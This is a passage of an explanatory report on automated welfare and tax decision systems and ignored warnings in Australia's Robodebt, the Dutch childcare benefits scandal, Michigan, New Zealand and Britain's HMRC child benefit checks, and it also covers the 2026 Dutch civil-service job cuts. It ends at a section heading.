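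Other recent changes make it easier for people to contest a debt. Since July 2026, a single hearing has been able to cover several disputes about the same claim, and people who cannot afford to repay may apply for a waiver up to four times a year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment law changes this week* (2026). Funding for further improvements is less certain. In October, Michigan and 13 other states sued the federal government for withdrawing several million dollars meant for their unemployment systems, according to Hedin's *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding* (2026).

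The agency moved current and historical account data from the old system to MiUI, and a similar transfer was one of the main sources of error in 2013. It has warned that some people may receive notices of late paperwork because of the changeover. This time it has promised to review each case individually and expects to excuse most of them, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). Claimants must still respond promptly to any questionnaire.

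## Australia's Robodebt: staff who noticed and were overruled

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a faulty calculation to bill current and former benefit recipients for money that many of them did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, affected at least 430,000 people, according to The Canberra Times. It was a rule-based system that matched benefit records with tax data, not AI. Like Michigan's MiDAS, it averaged people's earnings over periods when their earnings had varied. Robodebt stands out for how many people inside government recognized the fault, some of them before the scheme began.

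The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated both departments.

### How officers used to check a mismatch

For years, Human Services had compared the earnings people reported to Centrelink with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to review the person's file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that an officer would ask the employer for dated pay records to establish when the person had earned the money. Officers needed the dates because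 a person's benefit depends on their income in each fortnight, and the tax data gave only a total for the year.

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers seldom averaged a year's income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings had been regular.

By 2014 the compliance branch was under pressure to review many more cases. The department had stored data on about 860,000 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years to clear at the old pace, so it proposed a system that would write to recipients and ask them to explain the mismatch. If they could not show that the figures were wrong, or did not reply, the department would average their annual income and demand repayment. Officials had been able to require employers to produce pay records. Recipients now had to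 find those records themselves, some dating from 2010–11, without that power.

Officers began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, a year before the online system went live, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. In a pilot involving 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought the secretary might have heard the results orally, or that officials might have feared giving her bad news.

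### How averaging created a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system would spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she received benefits.

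The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that she receives A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut her benefit by A$450, to A$100. Over 13 fortnights, averaging would create a debt of A$5,850 when she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty fee, bringing the total to A$6,435.

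Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. It would also have given the right total under these rules if she had received benefits all year and earned A$900 and A$1,100 in alternate fortnights. The method produces large errors when people move between work and benefits, and most recipients had irregular incomes. Checking the annual total would not reveal the problem, because the A$26,000 figure is correct.

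In 2014, before the scheme started, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

The department's later statistics were less informative. It said that about 80 percent of its letters from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 percent error rate. Neither figure measured how many debts were wrong, because the 80 percent included debts based on income averaging, even false ones that people had failed to disprove.

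### What front-line staff reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process did not give her enough information to investigate a discrepancy properly. She raised this in early 2016 with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with more senior managers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19* (2022) lists her emails from January 2016 among the exhibits. She wrote them almost a year before the scheme became a public scandal, which makes them stronger evidence than most later testimony.

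On 25 January 2017 the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was "being misled". The Canberra Times, which dates the reply to February, reports that Taylor then met senior officials, who said they were considering her suggestions. Taylor retired in July, convinced that nothing would change.

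Campbell's assurance might have sounded right to anyone who had not done the old job, because officers had sometimes used averages before. Taylor knew how rarely they had done so and what other evidence they had required. An agency loses this kind of knowledge when it replaces its caseworkers. Here the agency still had it, and Taylor sent it directly to Campbell, who was in charge. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

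Other staff described managers who did not want to hear objections. One compliance officer, who worked on the scheme from May to December 2015 and gave evidence under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, described a "total obsession" with performance targets and said he learned that it was not the officers' role to question policy (news report, *Robodebt royal commission*). *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from employees who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

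Staff who gave evidence after the scandal may have remembered their doubts as clearer than they were, and those who had no doubts had less reason to come forward. The Royal Commission did not assume that the employees it heard from were typical. Experience also did not guarantee good judgment. The plan came from within the compliance branch, and two of the officials who developed it believed the law already allowed them to average income because they had misread a provision that permitted this only in specific circumstances.

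### Legal advice left out of the cabinet proposal

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required fortnightly figures. In January 2015 another official at the department strongly advised against the plan. Human Services responded by deleting the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its draft briefing, along with the statement that the law would have to change.

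The briefing that Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed on 20 February said that new legislation was necessary. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March left out averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know its history. It also found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal obstacle had disappeared.

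The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on a second investigation, into six people referred by the Royal Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers at Social Services while they prepared the cabinet submission. The lawyers and policy officials at Social Services had correctly recognized the fault, but they could not keep objecting to a feature they believed Human Services had dropped.

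That deception does not explain the silence of later years. In January 2017 an acting secretary of Human Services asked for advice on whether averaging was legal, and the Royal Commission found that Campbell had told staff to stop working on his request. An assistant director at Social Services who had worried about the scheme since early 2017 eventually got permission to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, which sent draft advice in August 2018. She kept pressing managers to act on it, but the department paid the bill and never had the advice finalized.

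Both departments commonly left legal advice in draft, which made it easier for senior officials not to see it. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the Royal Commission thought that sharing the Clayton Utz draft should have led Human Services to consult the government's top lawyer, the Solicitor-General, sooner. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places most of the blame for the scheme's illegality on the heads of the in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not seek independent advice. The Dutch tax administration also set aside a warning from one of its own lawyers.

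### Tribunal rulings that changed only single cases

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decisions. The tribunal ruled against averaging several times in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that someone had been overpaid. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt, effectively using the old process, from fortnightly salary records that it had the legal power to obtain.

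The department's own lawyers concluded that Carney had made no error of law, so the department did not appeal. But it kept averaging in other cases, and considered itself free to do so because not every tribunal member agreed with him. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the department did not tell other members about them or about its decision not to appeal, so the next person with the same problem had to win the argument again.

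Unlike Michigan's agency, Human Services had a way to pass the rulings to senior staff. The manager in charge of appeals sent summaries of them to the department's chief counsel in April and May 2017, and had included Carney's ruling by 18 May. Better software for tracking appeals would not have helped much, because the chief counsel was responsible for acting on the rulings and already had the summaries.

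An internal legal assessment of another adverse ruling, from May 2018, noted that an appeal would make the question of illegality public and undermine the scheme's "whole approach". By not appealing individual losses, the government avoided a higher-court ruling that it would have had to apply to everyone.

The tax office objected too. In a 2017 email, one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked Human Services to "cease and desist" from using its data until he had assurances about how the department was using them. Human Services insisted on continuing, according to InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022). The data-matching went on even though the tax office controlled data the scheme could not run without.

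### Misleading the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Two days later a manager asked the lawyer behind that advice for a new opinion on averaging as a "last resort". The Royal Commission found that this second opinion was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

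In February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply that included both opinions, but the Royal Commission found that a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, decided to withhold the earlier one. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the briefing Morrison had signed, and on 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services about the briefing's reference to new legislation. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions but falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to meet the original legal concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

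The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticized the scheme's planning and communication but gave substantial weight to a letter from the secretary of Social Services saying the scheme was lawful. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. Human Services also tried to shape the text. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), one of its former officials readily admitted this at a Royal Commission hearing, where the commission heard that senior staff "effectively co-wrote" the report.

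Ministers and departments cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was sound. An external check that fails in this way may be worse than none, because officials can cite it in answer to later complaints. The Ombudsman was also poorly placed to uncover the deception. It could learn from public complaints that debts were wrong, but it relied on the departments to disclose their own legal advice.

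In 2019, a draft of the Ombudsman's follow-up report contained a section on whether the scheme was legal. Renée Leon, who by then ran Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers gave her department draft advice that a woman challenging her debt in court had a good chance of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told him. The Royal Commission called her statement misleading but accepted that she had relied on poor advice from her chief counsel in 2018.

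### The advice that stopped the scheme

The woman in that case, Ms Masterton, had sued in the Federal Court in February 2019. Human Services recalculated her debt five days later, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. It took a similar approach when Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. But because of the cases, the department's lawyers still had to assess its chances in court, and they recommended seeking advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General.

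Human Services took five months to prepare and deliver the request. On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for demanding debts based solely on averaging. The responsible minister did not learn of this until 29 October, and Social Services did not receive the advice until 7 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

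| Warning | Date | Time until the November 2019 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Social Services' legal advice | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| Taylor's emails to managers | January 2016 | 46 months |
| Carney's tribunal ruling | March 2017 | 32 months |
| Clayton Utz's draft advice | August 2018 | 15 months |
| Solicitor-General's advice | September 2019 | 8 weeks |

The Solicitor-General raised the same objection as the 2014 advice and reached the same conclusion as Carney, who had given full reasons. Managers could ignore the people who gave these earlier warnings and face few consequences, but ministers could hardly overrule the government's most senior legal adviser on a point of law, especially with a court case pending in which they had no arguable defence.

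### Costs, compensation and sanctions

The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. Clarke's case study, which also describes the refunds and damages, puts the net cost at about A$3 billion.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Report*, the government promised in May 2020 to refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and it later reduced outstanding debts of this kind to zero. A court approved the settlement of a first class action in June 2021, and The Canberra Times put the total financial benefits to victims at A$1.7 billion. After the Royal Commission uncovered how much officials had known, the victims' lawyers challenged that settlement.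 In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Human Services had reviewed individual deaths without examining the scheme as a whole.

Few officials faced serious consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported on 16 inquiries into the conduct of current and former officials. According to SBS, it found that Campbell breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two other officials of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they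 made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

### Changes to the law since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations for the public and access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. Other recommendations addressed the warnings that officials had ignored. They included better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and the publication of significant tribunal decisions.

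Progress has been uneven. The government re-established the Administrative Review Council, which can examine systemic problems in official decision-making. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has also carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The general framework for automation has taken longer. The Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on the framework when it received the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), which called for reform of both policy and law. *Automated decision-making*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, also concluded that important steps remained.

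Carney, whose ruling the department had set aside, has since assessed the reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He argues that they protect individual rights better and may help prevent systemic harm, though this is untested. He thinks they do little about the deeper causes.

A later failure offers early evidence on whether officials now speak up sooner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines a system that penalizes job seekers who miss their obligations. The government had changed the law without updating the software to match, so the system may have cancelled people's benefits unlawfully. Employment department staff briefed the Ombudsman about one group of cancellations on 27 November 2024, nine days before a welfare organization raised its own concerns. In 2017, by contrast, officials hid a legal problem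 from the same office. But the software still had a basic fault, and one disclosure cannot show that the culture has changed across the public service.

### Staff who stayed but could no longer correct a case

The Royal Commission concluded that automation at the start of the scheme, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This is true of individual cases. The online system never phoned the employer of the woman in the earlier example. An officer who did would have found that she had stopped working, and would have closed her file.

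Putting people back into the process did not fix the scheme. In early 2017 the government added a manual step before any calculation that used averaging, but over the next three financial years averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 percent of debts. The people handling these cases were following the same faulty rule that officers had used in the manual version of 2015.

The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to hire many short-term employees to answer enquiries, and from 2018 it also used labour-hire companies. Officers who still worked there warned the department about its mistakes, and warnings continued after it ignored the first ones. Robodebt therefore cannot support the claim that agencies stop noticing their mistakes because they cut jobs.

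Officers lost the power to act on what they saw. Under the old process, an officer who doubted a figure could obtain the pay records and correct it without persuading a manager that the policy was wrong. Once the department took that task away, officers could protect people only by getting the rule changed, which required managers to listen. A department's refusal to listen does much more damage when its staff can no longer correct cases themselves.

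Losing the staff who notice errors and refusing to listen to them require different remedies. An agency that has lost its experienced officers can train new ones, sample its cases or look for patterns in its data. These steps would have done little for Human Services, because its own test had already shown in 2014 that averages were unreliable. It needed a body that could compel it to answer, such as a court or a tribunal whose rulings applied to every similar case. Giving officers the authority to block a debt they could not verify would also have helped.

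An agency that ignores its staff may eventually lose them. Taylor left after 18 months of trying to be heard. The temporary workers who joined later had never checked a mismatch the old way, so they were less likely to recognize what was missing. Some front-line employees told the Royal Commission that they feared giving people wrong advice about their rights. Nobody measured whether warnings became rarer as the workforce changed, but by 2018 the department had managers who did not want to know about problems and a growing number of staff who had never done the work that the software had replaced.

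## The Dutch tax administration: ignored warnings, lost staff and the 2026 job cuts

The Dutch tax administration also pays benefits, including one that covers part of the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, it made parents repay large sums, often because of a small mistake or missing document, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. About 69,000 parents had applied for compensation when registration closed at the end of 2023, according to the finance ministry's compensation office. By 2025 the office had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims.

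### A risk score without reasons

The tax administration used a risk-scoring model to choose some of the applications that its officials checked by hand. The model gave each application a score and selected those with the highest scores. Unlike the rule-based systems in Canada, Michigan and Australia, it had learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and related violations. A low income could also raise the score.

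*Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, found that the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had given a high score. They therefore could not tell whether the score reflected a real inconsistency or merely the applicant's foreign nationality, even though they had the application and could ask for documents. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could compare a score with the call.

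A model that learns from past checks can also reinforce its own bias. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 10 percent of the applications in each group are missing a document. If officials check 200 applications from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they will find about 20 incomplete applications in the first and 100 in the second. A model that counts every unchecked application as correct will then rate the second group five times as risky. Someone who compared all the checked files would find the same 10 percent rate in both groups, but an official who sees only their own caseload would have trouble noticing that the rates are the same.

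The model was only part of the problem. In the best-known episode, which officials called CAF 11, an anti-fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven and in 2014 stopped the benefits of parents who used it. Officials, rather than the model, chose the agency and treated its clients as a group. The team assumed that about 80 percent of the parents in such a group were at fault. Human involvement did little to protect these families, because the officials handling their cases presumed from the start that they were guilty.

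### How a small gap became a large debt

Parents received the childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the bill themselves. The tax administration read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing for that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 80 percent of it, or €9,600. The parent must pay the other €2,400 but can prove she paid only €1,900. Under the strict reading, she must repay all €9,600 over a €500 gap. Under the proportional approach the court adopted in 2019, the benefit would be 80 percent of the €11,500 she can account for, or €9,200, and she would repay €400. The strict reading makes her debt 24 times as large, and three years of the same mistake would bring it to €28,800.

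The tax administration also refused to adjust repayments to what a parent could afford if it decided that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. The families with the largest debts could therefore be the least able to repay them.

The strict reading also made the fraud checks look more successful than they were. An official who asked a flagged parent for several years of receipts would often find one missing, and the rule then required the parent to repay a large sum. That result would not have shown the official that the parent was honest or helped correct the model.

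### Palmen's memo and the other warnings

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, reviewed the Eindhoven case after the tax administration lost in court. In a memo dated 13 March 2017, she advised her managers that the administration had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow this advice, and she later told a parliamentary committee that they had stopped involving her in the matter. The memo became public only in the autumn of 2020.

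The National Ombudsman, working from outside the tax administration, reached a similar conclusion. In his August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), he examined 232 families from the Eindhoven case. He found that the tax administration had treated them with disproportionate harshness and taken far too long to make decisions, and he recommended an apology and compensation. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman in the Robodebt case, he got the substance right. But he could not enforce his recommendations, and his report did not lead to prompt compensation.

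The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, had noticed the pattern first. Her husband ran the childminding agency, and she saw one household after another receive the same accusation. She challenged the decisions from 2014, although the tax administration withheld documents from the courts. She also took the case to the Ombudsman and to members of parliament, two of whom, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers about it. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they found in internal documents.

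In November 2019 an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the tax administration had been institutionally biased against the Eindhoven parents, and the government agreed to compensate them. That was 32 months after Palmen's memo, 27 months after the Ombudsman's report and about five years after González Pérez began to object. Most other victims waited longer. The government promised each of them at least €30,000 in December 2020, but the office handling their claims was still working through the more complicated ones in 2025.

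*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed the legislature, the administration and the administrative courts. The courts' role weakens the case for relying on appeals to replace attentive officials. Michigan's judges overturned bad findings one at a time, but for years the Dutch court upheld the rule that caused much of the harm, which gave officials a reason to think they were applying the law correctly.

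### The 2016 departure scheme

While these cases were moving through the courts, the tax administration paid thousands of its staff to leave. In 2015 the state secretary for finance, Eric Wiebes, had presented a modernization programme in which data analysis would take over much of the routine work of checking and collecting taxes. The administration would cut about 5,000 jobs over several years and recruit about 1,500 people with other skills, many of them in data analysis.

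The programme's designers had counted on staff leaving gradually, but about 5,000 employees, roughly a sixth of the workforce, took up the voluntary departure scheme in 2016 alone. They left before the new systems could do their work.

Tjibbe Joustra and Hans Borstlap, who led the official inquiry, reported in January 2017 that a small circle of senior officials had designed the scheme and bypassed the usual financial checks. Employees in any job could apply, so managers had little control over which expertise they lost. The terms especially suited long-serving staff close to retirement, who were also the most likely to remember how the administration had handled unusual cases. The tax administration later had to recruit on a large scale to replace the staff it had lost.

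The dates do not support blaming the benefits scandal on these departures. The strict reading of the law was years old by 2016, and the anti-fraud team stopped the Eindhoven parents' benefits in 2014. Palmen wrote her memo after the departure scheme had closed, so the benefits department still employed someone who could recognize the fault and was willing to report it. The main inquiries attribute the scandal to the law, political pressure to stop fraud, and managers who did not act on warnings, rather than to the departure scheme.

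The scheme could still have prolonged the scandal, for example by leaving fewer experienced people to reopen old files, but nobody has measured such an effect. The scheme is better evidence that an agency can meet its target for departures and still lose people it needs, a risk that Denmark's tax agency also ran.

### The plan to cut 25,000 posts

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it wanted to cut about 25,000 full-time posts from central government by 2035. That is about 15.6 percent of the 160,016 posts at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026). The government aims to save €901 million in 2027 and €3.49 billion a year by 2035. The cabinet has yet to decide most of what AI will be involved, and will set out its goals and savings plans for AI only in the first quarter of 2027.

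Eric van der Burg, the state secretary in charge, can point out that central government has added about 46,500 posts since 2018, an increase of 41 percent. If it cut 25,000 posts and changed nothing else, it would still have about 19 percent more than in 2018. He also told van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that the government is the biggest competitor of other employers looking for staff, and that public support for government is falling. He thinks people should feel again that the government delivers for them.

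In answers to parliament in May, Kisteman and Van der Burg (2026, *Vragen van het lid Kisteman (VVD)*) linked some of the growth to additional tasks, including compensating people the government had harmed. The compensation posts may become unnecessary when the last claims are settled, but they show that a faulty system can require more staff than it saves.

AI has a smaller part in the plan than the headlines suggested. The government has not attributed any specific number of job cuts to it. *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Van der Burg cited non-binding motions in which parliament called for AI to raise the government's productivity by 20 percent. The government's own review was much more cautious, assuming a general efficiency gain of at most 0.5 percent a year, or about 4.4 percent over the nine years to 2035. That gain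 would supply roughly a third of the savings. If posts fall in proportion to savings, efficiency would account for about 8,000 of the job cuts, and the other 17,000 would depend on decisions to change or end some of the government's work.

The government's own review also found that earlier digitization and automation projects had not reduced staff and costs as expected, because new responsibilities and contractors offset part of the savings. This fits what happened to the tax administration after 2016.

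In a French trial, an AI assistant cut the time public employees spent on writing by about 12 percent and on summarizing documents by 16 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). An official who spends a quarter of the week on such tasks would save 3 to 4 percent of their working time. Newer AI agents can take over whole tasks and could save far more, but then fewer officials would read the cases themselves. The French government has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

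### Inspectorates, evaluations and advisers

Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy will bear most of the cuts, while the police and defence are exempt. According to Van der Burg's letter to parliament, one organization's staff could shrink by 60 percent in the most extreme case, others could lose around 45 percent, and many could lose about 20 percent. Expiring temporary budgets explain part of the largest reductions.

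Even so, a deep cut would matter more in an inspectorate than in most offices, because its staff look for faults that other officials have missed. Suppose 1 percent of all files contain a particular fault. An inspectorate that examines 500 randomly chosen files a year has less than a 1 percent chance of missing the fault entirely. If it loses 60 percent of its staff and can examine only 200, the chance rises to about 13 percent. Software that helped each inspector examine two and a half times as many files could make up the difference, provided it did not overlook the same fault.

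The government also plans to reduce other kinds of outside scrutiny. It wants to carry out far fewer policy evaluations than the current total of about 400 a year, and to cut the number of advisory bodies, now 28 permanent councils and about 150 committees, according to *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026). Many evaluations probably go unread, and a minister can still appoint a temporary committee when something goes wrong. But Donner's committee changed the government's position on the Eindhoven parents within months, after Palmen's memo and the Ombudsman's report had failed to. A smaller advisory system might save money, but the savings might not be worth it if the government abolishes the bodies that give unwelcome advice.

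### Fewer rules and fewer exceptions

Van der Burg hopes to make much of the work unnecessary. The government has promised to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year. Gemeente.nu's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026) reports that Van der Burg expects the largest gains from simpler policies with fewer exceptions.

The benefits scandal supports both sides of this argument. A benefit with advance payments, income tests and annual proof of costs creates many opportunities for error, and a simpler one would have trapped fewer parents. Simple rules are also easier to program, and their results are easier for officials to check by hand. But the rule that ruined so many parents was very simple. Anyone who could not prove the full payment lost the whole benefit. An exception for minor shortfalls would have prevented most of the harm in the earlier example. Whether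 fewer exceptions help therefore depends on what happens to people the remaining rule does not fit.

Members of parliament disagreed on the same point in early November. Renilde Huizenga of D66 argued that simpler procedures could give officials more room to treat people humanely, according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026). Stephan van Baarle of DENK compared the plan to a wrecking ball swung without regard for the effect on people. Huizenga's argument holds only if the government lets front-line staff keep the time that simpler procedures save, and a savings target gives it a reason not to.

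### Objections to the order of events

Critics have mainly objected that the government decided how many jobs to cut before it decided what work to stop doing. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) that the government should first ask which staff each ministry had added, why, and with what result. He listed areas he thought were already short of staff, including the settlement of the benefits scandal. The journalist Tom Lash told NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the government was taking the money away before it had worked out how to be more efficient.

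Van der Burg has said that the government must invest before it can save. The consultants who studied Phoenix recommended something similar. But the first €901 million of savings is due in 2027, and the cabinet will not begin to set out its plans for AI until that year. A ministry that has to save money before its software works may let people go early, as Canada, Denmark and the Dutch tax administration all did.

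Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, doubts that the government will meet its targets, because earlier cuts were followed by new hiring. She adds that AI can create work for governments, for instance when people use it to file complaints. If she is right about rehiring, staff numbers may recover within a few years, but the new staff may lack the expertise that was lost.

The unions' concerns are partly about procedure. When an earlier cabinet wanted to cut ministries' running costs by 22 percent, the union FNV (2024) asked the responsible minister for central coordination and access to each ministry's plans, and insisted that the collective agreement's procedures for reorganizations be followed. Those procedures protect employees who lose their posts. They can also let the people who know the work point out what a ministry is about to lose, if managers consult them before deciding.

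Van der Burg gave the tax administration as an example of where AI could help. He told EenVandaag that digital systems could check a great many tax returns, so fewer people would be needed. Van der Meer replied that much of government involves direct contact with citizens and businesses, where AI is harder to use, and he feared that Van der Burg was overestimating it. Both could be right, because checking figures against an employer's records is very different from deciding whether a parent with a missing receipt is dishonest. The tax administration also has few staff to spare. According to *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, an article on the opinion site Joop, staff shortages already often prevent it from collecting everything it is owed.

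The government has promised some protection. If it speeds up departures, it must keep staffing adequate and respect collective agreements, and it acknowledges in the letter that the cuts could disrupt services. The staffing requirement addresses the main mistake of 2016, when the tax administration could not control who left. But "adequate" may mean only enough people to process cases on time, and an office can meet that standard without anyone who would recognize a faulty score. The courts are also exempt from the cuts, so people should still be able to challenge a decision. A full plan for the civil service is due by the spring of 2027, and it could specify which expertise each agency must keep.

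### New Zealand's cuts and its welfare law

New Zealand is combining similar cuts with a change in the law. Its government plans to cut 8,700 public-service jobs, and in late May 2026 parliament passed the Social Security Modernisation Bill under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate. The law opens the way to automated decisions on welfare benefits, according to PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), a press release from the country's largest trade union. The union has an interest in opposing job losses, but it also cites a report by the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank. The report recommends that AI support rather than replace human judgment in decisions that affect people's rights, and uses Robodebt as a cautionary example. The Dutch cuts are larger and their effect on individual decisions is still unclear, whereas New Zealand has already changed the law for benefit recipients, many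 of whom would struggle to contest a mistake. The union says the government is also cutting IT teams across the public service, which could leave fewer people able to correct the software if benefits staff notice a fault.

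## Britain's child benefit checks: a safeguard dropped for lack of experienced staff

In the summer of 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began stopping child benefit for families who, according to travel records, had left the country. Most of them were still entitled to it. HMRC had tested the scheme the year before with a check that would have spared thousands of these families, but then postponed the check because the staff it trusted to carry it out were not available. The system only matched two sets of records and did not use machine learning.

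Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes HMRC's attempt to find parents who had moved without reporting it.

### What the payroll check involved

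The travel data came from the Home Office, the interior ministry, which gets them mainly from passenger details that airlines supply before a flight. Someone who cancels at the last minute can therefore still appear to have left. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not show where a person lived.

In the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death. Experienced compliance officers then checked the others against the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If a claimant had evidently kept working in Britain, the officers dropped the case and the family never heard about it. They removed 527 people this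 way, or 12 percent of the original matches.

A PAYE record does not prove that someone works in Britain, because PAYE also covers company pensions, and a pensioner can live anywhere. A mother whose pay stops for four months and then resumes from the same employer may have been on unpaid leave in Leeds, while one who receives a salary every month from a company she directs may be paying herself from Portugal. Officers had to weigh pay gaps, pensions, directorships and international employers together, which probably took some tacit knowledge as well as guidance.

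HMRC immediately stopped paying the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit checks. The team had just 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, so this was a good result. But the other 1,411 families were eligible and had still lost their payments, even though experienced staff had looked at their records.

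### More staff, less experience

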